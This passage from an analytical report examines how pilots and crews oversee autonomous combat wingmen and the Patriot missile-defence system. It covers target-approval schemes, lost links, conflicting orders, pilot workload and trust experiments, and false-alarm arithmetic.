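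More of the checking will happen after landing. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Human AI mission debrief enters Air Force through ARCADE*, Jensen's unit wants to be able to ask why the software did what it did, as a flight lead would ask a human wingman, and researchers are building an AI tool for this.

### "Live, live, die"

The best-known description of weapons approval dates from around the start of 2023, when Brigadier General Joseph Kunkel, a planner at Air Force headquarters, told reporters that a person would consent to any weapon leaving the aircraft. He imagined a wingman with three potential targets and an airman giving it an order like "live, live, die", meaning that it should leave two alone and destroy the third, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Live, live, die’*.

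At the same briefing Major General Scott Jobe, from Air Combat Command, expected the approval to be "some sort of designation on a screen or a button". The person would pick a particular track, communicate with the wingman and have it engage. Jobe thought that some non-explosive attacks might need approval too, because they could do as much harm as a missile if they went wrong. (In military usage these include jamming and cyberattacks.)

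An advantage of the scheme is that the pilot gives a verdict on every contact. Marking an aircraft "live" is a decision to spare it, which a log can distinguish from a contact the pilot has not yet answered. If the wingman later attacked a track marked "live", an investigator would know from the log that the fault arose after the pilot's decision.

Kunkel's phrase leaves unclear whether the software would prompt the pilot again if an aircraft marked "live" turned and attacked the wingman. A "die" decision may also become outdated if the missile is launched 30 seconds later and the target has answered an IFF query in the meantime. The two generals also did not settle what kind of control they meant. Jobe spoke of a human "in or on the loop", which covers both consent and veto, while the July 2026 press release describes consent.

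Jobe also suggested thinking of the wingman as an extension of the fighter's own weapons bay. The comparison is fair when the fighter's sensors are also tracking the target, because the pilot then knows about as much as they would before firing their own missile. It is weaker when the wingman is far ahead and nobody else can see the target, since the pilot is mostly deciding whether to trust the wingman's identification.

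### One target, a group, or a type of target in an area

No public document sets out how broad a CCA pilot's approval can be. Officials have described approval of individual tracks. But in the July press release General Dale White, who oversees the Pentagon's critical major weapons programmes, said the aircraft could carry out the firing sequence autonomously "within pilot-defined parameters". Those parameters might be as narrow as a single track and a time limit, or as broad as a volume of airspace and a description of what to attack. The analysis below therefore covers possible designs.

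In the narrowest form of authorisation, the pilot approves an attack on one specific aircraft, such as the nearest of four approaching. The pilot decides, on the evidence available at that moment, that this track should be attacked. The software determines which tracks to show, how to label and rank them, and when to launch. If the pilot had ten seconds and a clear sign that the aircraft was friendly, it is reasonable to ask why they approved the attack.

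Even here, the pilot has approved a track rather than the aircraft itself. When two aircraft fly close together or cross paths, tracking software can confuse them, so that the approved track follows the wrong one. The wingman would then shoot down the wrong aircraft even though the pilot's decision was correct. A cautious design would cancel the approval whenever the software's estimated probability that it was still following the same object fell.

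Suppose the pilot approves all four at once. The pilot has decided that every one of them is hostile, and the software chooses the order of attack. If the approval covers a fixed list of four tracks, it is much like four separate approvals with less time spent on each. If it covers "the formation heading south", the software also determines which aircraft belong to the formation. A friendly fighter chasing the formation could then be counted as a fifth member without the pilot having made any decision about it.

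With the broadest approval, the pilot permits attacks on any enemy fighter in a block of sky for the next ten minutes. The pilot chooses the place, the period and the description of the target, but not the particular aircraft. They also implicitly judge that no friendly or civilian aircraft that the software would mistake for an enemy fighter will enter the block. If one enters in the eighth minute and is attacked, the pilot may never have seen its track, so it makes little sense to ask why they attacked that aircraft. It is fair to ask whether they had good reason to think the block was clear and why they chose ten minutes instead of two.

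Such a decision resembles a commander's choice of weapons control status, but the pilot would make it while flying a fighter and knowing less about friendly traffic than a battle manager does. Current Air Force policy appears to rule it out for CCAs.

The military case for wider approvals will persist, though, because a pilot who has to approve each target needs a working link and a few free seconds every time, and an enemy will try to deny both. If the Air Force widens approvals, the log should store the exact terms the pilot accepted, including the time limit and the description. Otherwise a board might see only that the pilot pressed "approve" and treat all three decisions as the same.

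### What the flight tests covered

The public tests cover many parts of this sequence, but usually not together. In the first test in the table, two fighter pilots each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyries at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, as Hodges reported for the Air Force's research laboratory in *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-22 Pilot Controls 'CCA Surrogate' Drone from Cockpit* described the second, a company-funded flight over Nevada. For the last, Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* listed what the Air Force withheld.

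| Date | Who gave the orders, and how | Aircraft directed | Simulated or undisclosed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | F-16C and F-15E pilots in flight; interface undisclosed | Two XQ-58As for each pilot | Air combat training scenario; orders undisclosed | Hodges |
| October 2025 | F-22 pilot in flight; tablet with GRACE software | MQ-20 | Stand-in for a CCA; few mission details | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
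| February 2026 | F-22 pilot in flight; Bashi interface | MQ-20 | Stand-in for a CCA; mock combat | AviationPros |
| Announced May 2026 | F-35 pilot on the ground; tablet and satellite link | MQ-20 | Stand-in for a CCA; no weapons use reported | Air & Space Forces Magazine |
| July 2026 | Supervisor on the ground; approval screen undisclosed | YFQ-44A | Real missile launch, digital target | New Atlas |
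| October 2026 | F-22 pilot in flight; interface undisclosed | YFQ-44A | Simulated combat tasks; manoeuvres, tasks and software undisclosed | Airforce Technology |

Air & Space Forces Magazine dated the first F-22 flight to 17 October, but Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) gave 21 October. After General Atomics announced the flight, Lockheed Martin's advanced-projects arm, Skunk Works, said it had "led and orchestrated" the demonstration. Lockheed Martin (2025) added that the pilot had commanded the drone to carry out "a specific mission profile", which could mean anything from starting a rehearsed routine to directing a changing fight. Both companies were promoting products, and neither released data on mistakes or delays.

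*Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (Stassis, 2026) reports that an Air Force spokesperson called the July missile inert, whereas New Atlas called it live. Both may be right if the missile had a working motor but no explosive warhead. The Vengeance's November shot was also at a digital target, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons* (Stassis, 2026). Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* reports that earlier tests of the aircraft had checked that it carried out operator commands precisely, but an aircraft can do that after proposing the wrong target.

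No public account describes an American fighter pilot in flight ordering a wingman to fire a real missile at a physical aircraft.

In a US Navy test in December 2025, a virtual F/A-18 directed two real target drones running Shield AI's software to defend patrol areas against two simulated aircraft, according to Southern Maryland News Net. The drones responded when the simulated aircraft tried to enter the patrol areas.

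Australia has come closest to the whole sequence. The Ghost Bat destroyed a real target drone in its December 2025 test, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2025), although the authorisation came from the E-7A, not a fighter.

None of these accounts mentions a pilot refusing a proposed target, a friendly aircraft straying into the area or an enemy jamming the link during an attack. The Air Force may have tested all three situations in simulators or in secret. Without published results, outsiders cannot estimate how often a pilot would catch a bad target proposal.

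### When the link fails

In September 2024, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said that armed collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) had to be under "tight control", which for him included line-of-sight communications, a direct link that neither obstacles nor the curve of the Earth can block. If the aircraft lost contact, they would return to base by default (Breaking Defense, *CCA drones may not be tied to NGAD, need line-of-sight control*, 2024).

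It is unclear whether that is still the rule. The F-35 pilot in the 2026 test sent orders through a satellite, and Anduril called the July shot a "beyond-line-of-sight" strike. So the Air Force seems to have relaxed at least part of Kendall's condition, or to be exploring the effects of doing so. It may have kept the return-to-base requirement.

Returning home when contact is lost is the safest default for anyone the wingman might hit by mistake, but it also gives the enemy an easy way to remove wingmen from a fight, as Kendall acknowledged. The Air Force has not disclosed how long contact must be lost before the aircraft turns back. If the limit is too short, a few seconds of jamming could send every wingman home, but if it is too long, the wingmen will keep following orders that the pilot may be trying to cancel.

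According to C4ISRNET, the software in an older military research programme, DBM, was meant to keep drones on task while their operators were out of contact, but not to let them release a weapon until a person had checked. A wingman could likewise keep searching while out of contact but hold its fire.

The hardest moment comes between approval and launch. Suppose a pilot marks a track "die", the link fails, and the wingman reaches its firing position five seconds later. Kendall said the Air Force would not have aircraft "doing engagements uncontrolled", which suggests that the wingman should break off. But the pilot arguably exercised control already by approving the target. No public rule settles whether the wingman may fire. If it does fire, and the pilot has learned since the link failed that the target is friendly, the pilot should be judged only on what they knew when the link failed.

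The test pilot in War on the Rocks notes that traditional aircraft follow a fixed set of approved actions when they lose contact, so everyone knows in advance what they will do, whereas newer autonomous software may not follow a script. This is a strong argument for putting the lost-link routine in the flight autonomy layer and writing it as fixed rules, because other people depend on it being predictable. For example, a wingman that has lost its link may cross airspace defended by a friendly Patriot battery on its way home, and the battery's crew will see a track coming from the direction of the enemy.

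### Handovers and conflicting orders

An autonomous wingman will often have several controllers in one flight. Jensen expects that "potentially dozens of different people" will interact with it over a day. A pilot who is short of fuel might hand the aircraft to another pilot, or a ground operator might launch it for a fighter crew that took off elsewhere.

Australia's test is the best public example of how to arrange this. According to Boeing, the three aircraft took off from separate places, and an operator on the E-7A then took "custodianship" of the Ghost Bat, becoming responsible for safety and for overseeing the engagement. An Australian officer explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test* that the custodian gave the authority to fire once the fighter crew had handed over the target.

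The advantage of a custodian is that one position holds the authority at any given time, even though several crews contribute. But the person who authorises the shot may not have the best view of the target.

The Air Force has not published what a CCA does if a handover fails halfway. Each pilot could believe the other has control, or both could send orders. The Air Force also has not said publicly whether the first pilot's approval remains valid after the second takes over. It probably should not, because the second pilot has not seen the evidence behind the approval and may not know the approval exists. Requiring fresh approval would add a few seconds but make it much easier to tell afterwards whose decision it was.

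Conflicting orders arise partly from disagreement over who controls the wingmen. *Cockpit or Command Center*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives an example. F-35s and their CCAs are hunting enemy fighters when the command centre learns of an attack on a valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away. The centre redirects the CCAs to protect that aircraft, and the F-35s continue without them, at greater risk than planned.

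The study recommends choosing the controller according to the mission. Pilots should direct wingmen in most offensive air combat, where conditions change quickly. Command centres should usually direct them in planned attacks on supply lines, and troops on the ground might take control when aircraft are supporting them. This is sensible, but the initial choice may not last the whole mission. In the study's own example, the wingmen start under a pilot in air combat, the mission type that most favours pilot control, and the command centre then takes control of them.

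Someone has to decide in advance which order the software follows when two conflict. If the latest order always takes priority, a pilot and a command centre could keep reversing each other. If the senior controller's order always takes priority, a pilot could lose control of a wingman in the middle of an attack. The software could also reject both orders and request clarification, but that takes time and needs a working link. The Air Force has not said publicly which of these a CCA does, or whether it has left the choice to each mission's planners.

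Whatever the rule is, the pilot needs to know at once that someone else has redirected the wingman. If the tablet shows only that the aircraft has changed course, the pilot may mistake the new order for a fault and try to correct it.

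## Managing attention, workload and trust in the cockpit

A pilot has to look away from everything else and at the tablet to notice that a wingman has changed course. Fighter pilots had little attention to spare even before they had wingmen to supervise. In *What it might be like for Air Force fighter pilots to command*, Roza quotes a historian who says the F-16's head-up display shows 20 key pieces of information and its control stick has about 16 functions. The radio is also busy. Pilots call the resulting overload "helmet fire", according to Aerospace Testing International.

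A pilot with wingmen has to fly the aircraft, fight the enemy and supervise the software. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) point out in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that people can switch quickly between such tasks but solve complex problems one at a time. While a pilot judges whether one wingman's target is hostile, a second wingman can drift off its patrol line unnoticed.

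How often the pilot checks a wingman depends largely on trust, meaning a willingness to rely on the software without looking. A pilot who trusts it too much may approve a wrong target because the last 20 proposals were right, a form of automation bias. One who trusts it too little may miss an enemy missile launch while repeatedly checking a wingman that is working properly. Trust is "calibrated" when it matches the software's reliability at a particular task. A pilot might sensibly leave a wingman to hold its patrol line for minutes at a time but closely check every target it proposes.

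Even professional pilots' trust in software does not always match the evidence. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, reviewed about 200 hours of tests in which software controlled a two-seat light aircraft. The safety pilot's hand hovered over the switch that disengaged the software during take-off and moved away in cruise. The caution during take-off was reasonable, since a fault near the ground leaves little time to recover. But in tests that required rocking the aircraft back and forth, the pilots accepted larger and faster motions when they were flying than when the software was, although they knew the software had finer control. Two test pilots and three engineers rated their own trust afterwards from recordings, so the ratings are rough.

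### How many wingmen one pilot can supervise

Roboticists call the number of robots that one person can control "fan-out". A common estimate is:

aircraft per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long an aircraft can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to understand the aircraft's problem, decide what to do and give the order.

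Suppose a wingman can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of the operator's attention. One operator could then handle an estimated 60 / 15 + 1 = 5 wingmen. Each takes 15 seconds out of every 75, so five fill the operator's time. The figures are illustrative, because the Air Force has not published measured times for its collaborative combat aircraft.

A fighter pilot cannot spend all of that time on wingmen. If flying and fighting take up 60% of the pilot's attention, the remaining 40% is enough for 0.4 × 75 / 15 = 2 wingmen. Even a ground operator with no aircraft to fly should probably not take on five. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. With a 70% ceiling, that operator could manage three.

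These calculations also assume that the operator responds at once. Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to the interaction time in the denominator. A wingman may wait because the pilot is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. If the average wait is 15 seconds, a full-time operator can handle 60 / (15 + 15) + 1 = 3 aircraft instead of five. At 40% attention, this falls to 1.2, so the pilot can barely manage one.

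Simultaneous alerts make the waits longer. If two wingmen request help at random times, and the pilot has nothing else to do, about one request in five arrives while the pilot is dealing with the other wingman. In combat the requests are unlikely to be random, because one enemy formation can prompt all the wingmen to propose targets at once. Two problems that each need 15 seconds of undivided attention would take 75 seconds in total for a pilot who can spare only 40% of their attention. A wingman flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers nearly 19 kilometres in that time. Five simultaneous problems would take the same pilot just over three minutes.

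Cummings and Mitchell tested their version with a simulation in which one operator supervised four drones attacking air defences. Including the waits cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, mainly because operators lost situation awareness and did not realise that a drone needed them. In a highly automated version, where they only had to step in when something went wrong, the cut was still 36%. A veto arrangement therefore shortens the queue, but the operator still has to notice what needs vetoing. Cummings and Mitchell treat even these reduced numbers as upper limits on how many aircraft a person could control, not as predictions.

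Trust affects the estimate through neglect time. In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood tried to measure neglect time by letting simulated robots run by themselves until they got stuck. The results were too high, because real users stepped in early when they saw trouble ahead and gave short, easy goals to robots they did not trust. A nervous pilot who checks a wingman every 20 seconds instead of every 60 can supervise 0.4 × 35 / 15, or about 0.9 wingmen, and so cannot keep up with even one.

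A pilot's overconfidence can raise the calculated fan-out. If the pilot leaves each wingman alone for three minutes, the same calculation gives just over five, although the software is no more reliable than before. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) therefore distinguishes how long a robot can manage alone from how long its operator thinks it can. The larger the gap, the further actual fan-out fell below what the robot's ability would allow. In the study's experiment, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out. A report that a pilot "controlled" many wingmen is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often they needed attention and did not get it.

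### The Air Force's larger numbers

From 2022 Air Force leaders talked of two to five wingmen for each crewed fighter, and two seemed the most likely. In January 2025 Major General Joseph Kunkel, then in charge of force design, said that testing and simulations pointed to a ratio "bigger than we thought", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*. He said that fairly simple software had cut pilots' workload enough to make this possible. The ratio and the data behind it are classified. On the same day Jim Taiclet, chief executive of Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-35, said that an F-35 could already control up to eight drones.

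Public flight tests have been much smaller, with one or two wingmen per pilot. Lockheed Martin and the University of Iowa have also flown two L-29 jets under AI control against simulated enemies. A battle manager in the back seat of a third jet chose the targets on a touchscreen, with orders such as "Hawk One engage adversary number two". Someone else was flying that jet, so the battle manager could give far more than 40% of their attention to the two L-29s. Gabe Beard, who manages Lockheed Martin's tactical AI work, told Aerospace Testing International that "we are currently crawling" in how people send commands to the AI.

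Kunkel may still be right, because the fan-out estimate assumes that every aircraft works separately and needs its own share of attention, whereas a pilot can send four wingmen to patrol a line with one order. A high ratio is plausible for decoys or aircraft that only carry sensors, but much less so for eight armed wingmen that each propose targets, since approving eight targets properly takes about eight times as long as approving one.

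Other officials are less optimistic. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, told a conference on 1 December 2026 that cognitive load was "literally overwhelming the ability of our operators" to do everything asked of them. Cropsey was speaking generally at that point, but he went on to say that the Air Force still had to make a very complex battle simple for the people directing CCAs. His remarks probably deserve more weight than Kunkel's because they are nearly two years newer and officials seldom exaggerate the problems of their own programmes.

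A second crew member is an old solution to this problem. In a paper that Roza describes, the former F-16 pilot Heather Penney pointed out that the F-4 Phantom of the 1960s needed one to manage its sensors and weapons, and that better cockpit design later let a single pilot do both jobs in the F-15. Cockpit design may eventually let a single pilot manage wingmen too. Until it does, a two-seat fighter has an obvious advantage, because one person can watch the wingmen while the other flies.

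### Experiments with pilots and several drones

The published experiments are small, but they measure things that the Air Force's statements leave out, such as how often people accept a wrong proposal. The most worrying result comes from a French study, *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026), which put 40 military aircrew, aged about 24 on average, in a virtual-reality cockpit. They flew a 15-minute low-level route. Every 90 seconds, the display showed a picture of a target and a short statement about its position relative to a reference point, and the aircrew had up to 10 seconds to judge whether the statement was correct.

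Half of the statements were wrong, so guessing would have produced errors about 50% of the time. On the first flight, the two groups of aircrew had error rates of 48% and 51%, no better than chance. They took an average of 7.5 and 7.9 seconds to answer, which was most of the time available. Requests came only once every 90 seconds, so a long queue cannot explain the errors.

The experiment shows that a person can spend several seconds on a proposal, press a button and add nothing to the machine's judgement. In a log that recorded only the delay and the button press, this would look like careful review. The results do not mean that pilots would approve half of all bad targets, because the task was an unfamiliar spatial puzzle and a real approval would draw on more information than one picture. Much of the difficulty was inexperience, as one group's error rate fell to 25% after 45 minutes of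 practice.

In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) studied what happens when the software's advice is wrong. Their 28 participants, half of them military pilots, sat in an F-16 simulator and directed four CCAs from a tablet. In each mission, they sorted five tracks into real air-defence targets and decoys. The tablet showed a confidence score for each track, and under the rules of engagement a score above 80% counted as a recommendation to attack. Participants could check the score by opening the data from each wingman's sensors.

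When the scores were misleading, participants classified fewer tracks correctly, followed the recommendations less often and trusted the system less. Average trust was 3.8 out of 5 in missions that began with good advice and 2.4 in missions that began with bad advice. In one mission the first three scores were right and the last two wrong, and in another the order was reversed. In both, trust stayed close to the level set by the early scores, even though participants learned after each decision whether they had been right.

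This could be dangerous in combat, where a wingman might identify targets well for half an hour and then do badly once the enemy starts jamming its sensors. A pilot who was slow to lose trust in it would approve the next target too easily. The finding needs independent replication, since both researchers work for CAE, a simulation and training company that also paid for the study. The experiment also raises a question about blame, because participants who attacked a decoy with a high score were following their rules but could have looked at the sensor data.

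In laboratory work, one unreliable machine can make people distrust the reliable ones beside it, but this seems to happen less with aircraft. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes a test of this effect on 13 experienced fighter pilots by US Air Force researchers led by Joseph Lyons. In a cockpit simulator, each pilot monitored four CCAs, reported odd behaviour and chose one for a strike. Four of the six scenarios included an unreliable aircraft. The pilots rated it as more work than the others, but did not trust the other three significantly less. Lyons warned against relying on one study with so few people. If the result holds, a single unreliable wingman will mainly take up the pilot's time, which is still a serious problem when the pilot has enough attention for only two.

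Remembering where several drones are may be harder than engineers expect. In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response to Understand Situational Awareness*, Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025) asked five military helicopter pilots to assign tasks to up to seven drones on a map. The pilots were occasionally told to look at a particular drone, and eye-tracking cameras measured how long they took to find it. The median rose from 0.48 seconds with two drones to 0.80 with three, and the researchers concluded that awareness appeared to decline beyond two. The evidence for that limit is weak, because none of the differences was statistically significant and the median with four drones was 0.54 seconds, almost as quick as with two. However, the pilots did not have to fly, so the experiment may have underestimated the difficulty of the job.

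*Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) tested a common proposal for keeping trust at the right level, which is to have the software explain itself. In the study, 24 US Army aviators worked on several computer tasks at once, and automation took over some of the work when a model estimated that they were overloaded. Displays that explained what the automation was doing and why increased the aviators' workload and reduced their understanding of the situation. When the aviators could decide when to hand over a task, instead of having the change forced on them, they understood the situation better and spent less time watching work that the automation was already doing. The paper recommends plain displays by default, with explanations on demand.

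That fits Cropsey's wish for simplicity, but it creates a problem for accountability, because a screen that shows only "hostile" is quick to read but gives the pilot almost nothing to judge. The Army experiment did not involve identifying targets, a task in which seeing the reasons may justify the extra seconds. A sensible compromise would be to keep the supporting evidence one tap away and log whether the pilot had time to open it.

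### AI that flies the pilot's own aircraft

Software can also free some of the pilot's attention by flying the crewed fighter. The American research agency DARPA pursued this in its Air Combat Evolution programme. *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (Moscioni, 2025) says the pilot would choose the strategy, targets and weapons, and the software would handle the detailed manoeuvring. In 2020 an AI agent beat an Air Force F-16 pilot in all five rounds of a simulated dogfight. The work then moved to the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 converted for research, which AI agents have flown in real air combat manoeuvres.

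Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off and take over, but DARPA said they never had to during mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 in 2023. This is good evidence that the software could fly close to another jet without alarming experienced pilots. It is weaker evidence about ordinary service, because the safety pilots' main job was to watch the software, whereas the programme was meant to free pilots for other tasks.

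Helsing demonstrated its Centaur software in 2025 on the Gripen, a Swedish fighter made by Saab (Taylor, 2025, *Autonomous fighter jet design CA-1 Europa unveiled by Helsing*). The flights used the single-seat Gripen E, so the pilot was also the safety pilot. According to Saab, Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft in combat beyond visual range and cued the pilot to fire. The pilot therefore still decided whether to shoot, but the software influenced when the pilot had to decide. A pilot who disagreed with a cue would have only a short time to refuse it before the chance to fire passed.

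Saab has since flown its own AI agent on the Gripen E, including in combat scenarios beyond visual range, according to Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*. The company says similar agents could help a pilot in the cockpit or fly an uncrewed aircraft alongside a crewed one. It expects operational testing or use within months, according to Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems*. Saab has not published how often its pilots took back control.

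Unlike a pilot supervising a distant wingman, a pilot aboard the aircraft feels a wrong turn at once and can take the controls without a data link. But the pilot must be paying enough attention to recognise that the turn is wrong, and a pilot with a target list to manage may not be.

The University of Iowa experiment, reported in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026), tested this division of attention. Pilots rode through live air combat manoeuvres with autonomous agents in simulated control of the aircraft, while working on other tasks related to the fight. They did this with and without a new "attention calibration system", meant to help them divide their attention between those tasks and monitoring the autonomy. The researchers measured where the pilots looked, how they held their heads, their workload, their trust and how well they did the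 tasks.

With the system on, pilots performed their tasks better, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower workload. The public abstract gives no sample size or figures for these changes, so it is unclear how much the system helped. Higher trust is also a benefit only if the autonomy is reliable enough to justify it. A system that made pilots comfortable could produce all three results and still leave them slower to catch a fault. The most useful additional measure would be how quickly pilots took over after the autonomy made a dangerous mistake, with the system on and off.

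### From trials to combat

Students and other volunteers without flying experience are useful for finding general limits on attention and faults in a display. If a student cannot tell which of two wingmen is asking for help, a pilot under fire may have the same trouble. These volunteers are less useful for predicting how many wingmen a pilot can manage or how a pilot will react to one that performs badly. For example, Lyons's fighter pilots did not show the spread of distrust seen in the laboratory. Scielzo and Lin compared military pilots with people who had almost no flying experience, and found the pilots readier to trust technology in general. But the pilots were also about 17 years older on average, so age may explain the difference more than flying does.

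Test flights probably understate the danger of pilots trusting the software too much, because test pilots know that it is experimental and usually know what it is about to attempt. A squadron pilot on a fortieth uneventful sortie is likely to watch it less closely. Test pilots are still the right people to fly a new system first, because they can recognise a dangerous manoeuvre and describe precisely what went wrong.

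Short trials make this worse, because experimenters have to plant many errors to get useful results in 15 minutes. In the French experiment, half of the statements were wrong, and people who see errors that often have good reason to stay alert. If a wingman in service misidentified one target in a thousand, a pilot could fly for months without seeing a mistake and then have only a few seconds to catch the first one.

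Chance can also distort results when there are few planted errors. A perfect score on ten planted errors is statistically compatible with a pilot missing about one in four over the long run. Short trials are better at comparing two displays, or the same display with and without alerts, than at estimating how many wrong approvals a war would produce. They also cannot reproduce fear or the fatigue of several weeks of fighting.

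Larger exercises can fill part of the gap. The CCAs' first will be Emerald Flag, which *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick, 2026) describes as a new opportunity to test how they work with crewed aircraft. The Air Force could use it to count the alerts pilots miss and the bad proposals they approve, and to measure how long they take over each, with one wingman and then with several. Publishing even rough totals would support its claims about larger formations better than another statement that the ratio has grown.

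## Supervising an interceptor battery

Rare errors are an even bigger problem for a missile-defence crew than for a pilot with wingmen. Hawley recalls that Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air-defence centre after the 2003 invasion of Iraq, described the work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The stage of the engagement and the battery's mode determine what the crew can still change in that minute.

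### From detection to interception

Two people do most of the work in a Patriot control station. According to *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), the tactical control officer identifies tracks and decides whether to engage them, while the tactical control assistant helps with identification and fires the missile. The study was an MIT student project based on public manuals, lecture notes and press reports, so its timings are only rough estimates.

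An engagement starts when the radar detects an object, often with help from radar aircraft and other sensors. Bertuccelli allows about 20 seconds for detection. The crew has almost no influence at this stage, because it cannot see an object that the sensors have missed.

The computer then classifies the object as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or something else, using the radar's measurements. One possible label is "anti-radiation missile", a weapon that homes in on a radar's own signal. A crew that sees this label will believe that the battery itself is under attack and may be entitled to fire in self-defence. The Army knew from its own tests that Patriot sometimes got these labels wrong. It assumed that operators would make up for the errors but never tested whether they could, according to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme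 for fitting equipment to the people who use it.)

The crew can contribute most at the next step, identification. It has to establish whose object this is from its position, speed, electronic emissions and any reply to an IFF query. The console shows friendly tracks in green, unknown ones in amber and hostile ones in red. If there is no IFF reply, the crew can call up the track's flight history or check with a radar aircraft. For a ballistic missile, it can check the computer's predicted impact point. Bertuccelli allows 10 to 60 seconds for identification.

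The crew may also have information that the computer lacks, such as that a friendly flight is due back along that route, but someone has to pass it on to them. After the 2003 war, a Defense Science Board task force (2005) advising the Pentagon on Patriot's performance found that air-defence systems shared data so poorly that a battery could be "very much alone".

The remaining steps are authorisation, launch and flight. Unless the rules already allow the shot, the crew needs permission from whoever holds engagement authority. Choosing a launcher and loading data into the interceptor take roughly another 20 seconds. After launch, the crew will abort the interceptor only if something has made them reconsider the decision to fire.

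| Stage | What the crew can change in semi-automatic mode | What the crew can change in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Almost nothing | Almost nothing |
| Classification | It can question the label for as long as it withholds approval | It can question the label, but only until the system fires |
| Identification | It can correct the identity, and the system waits | It can correct the identity, but the system does not wait |
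| Authority | It can ask for permission before approving the shot | Very little, because choosing this mode in effect gave permission in advance |
| Launch | It must authorise the shot | It can stop the shot |
| Flight | It can abort the interceptor | It can abort the interceptor |

Bertuccelli's estimates add up to between 50 and 100 seconds. He gives flight times of three to four minutes for one type of Iraqi missile and six to seven for another, but the crew can't use all of that time, because the radar may not pick up the missile until well into its flight and the interceptor needs time to reach it. In one of the 2003 friendly-fire cases, the crew had less than 10 seconds to decide.

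*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) notes that Patriot also has separate manual and automatic settings for identification. A crew can therefore be in semi-automatic mode for launches while the computer classifies tracks as hostile or friendly. The crew's approval then protects a friendly aircraft only if someone checks the computer's classification before approving the launch. According to the same study, in some of the 2003 incidents a person approved an attack on a track that the system had misidentified.

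### A mode designed for nuclear war

Patriot's automatic mode was better suited to Safeguard, the anti-nuclear system it came from. Once someone authorised Safeguard to engage, its computer controlled most of the battle. There was little friendly traffic at the edge of space, the warheads were extremely fast, and a wasted interceptor mattered far less than a warhead that got through. A human check during the battle would have taken time and probably prevented few mistakes.

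The designers of such a system had little reason to provide what Hawley calls "decision leverage points", where operators can influence the engagement logic while it is running. Patriot inherited this design, and Hawley describes its automatic mode as mostly all-or-none. A system with more of these points might, for example, pause when a track's label had just changed, or when its path suggested a missile but an IFF reply suggested an aircraft.

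When the Army fielded Patriot, it saw the danger and told crews not to use automatic mode. The system had this mode because the Safeguard logic was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies. That changed with the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot had to stop ballistic missiles in engagements too fast and complicated for a person to take part in every step. Despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, Patriot did not shoot any down, and the Army came home very confident in the system. By 2002, Army guidance made automatic engagement the default, according to Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita.

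During the 2003 war, commanders improvised by putting launchers on standby, so that a battery could stay in automatic mode without firing. This let them check each track a second time, but standby was only another on/off control.

### False alarms

Whether a crew should approve each shot depends partly on how many friendly aircraft are nearby. Suppose an enemy fires 10 missiles and the system correctly flags 99% of them, producing 9.9 genuine alarms on average. Suppose it also mistakes 0.1% of friendly tracks for missiles. With 1,000 friendly tracks there will be one false alarm:

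1 / (1 + 9.9) = about 9% of alarms are false

With 5,000 friendly tracks there will be five:

5 / (5 + 9.9) = about 34% of alarms are false

The system is equally accurate in both cases. An engineer could truthfully call it 99.9% reliable with friendly aircraft even if a crew found that one alarm in three was false.

Suppose a crew must now approve each shot, and that it rejects four out of five false alarms but also one genuine alarm in 20. With 5,000 friendly tracks, the crew saves four aircraft and lets through half a missile on average. With 1,000 tracks, it still lets through half a missile but saves only 0.8 of an aircraft. With no friendly aircraft in the area, requiring approval only does harm.

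If each aircraft carries two people and every interceptor hits, approval in the busy sky saves lives overall as long as a missile that gets through kills fewer than about 16 people on average. In the quieter sky, the threshold is about three. These figures are invented, but they suggest an answer to Bertuccelli's question of why crews kept using automatic mode when they knew the radar could produce false targets. He estimated that a missed missile could kill thousands, while a mistaken shot at a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than 10. A crew that thinks in those terms will tolerate many false alarms. An airliner with 300 people on board would change the calculation.

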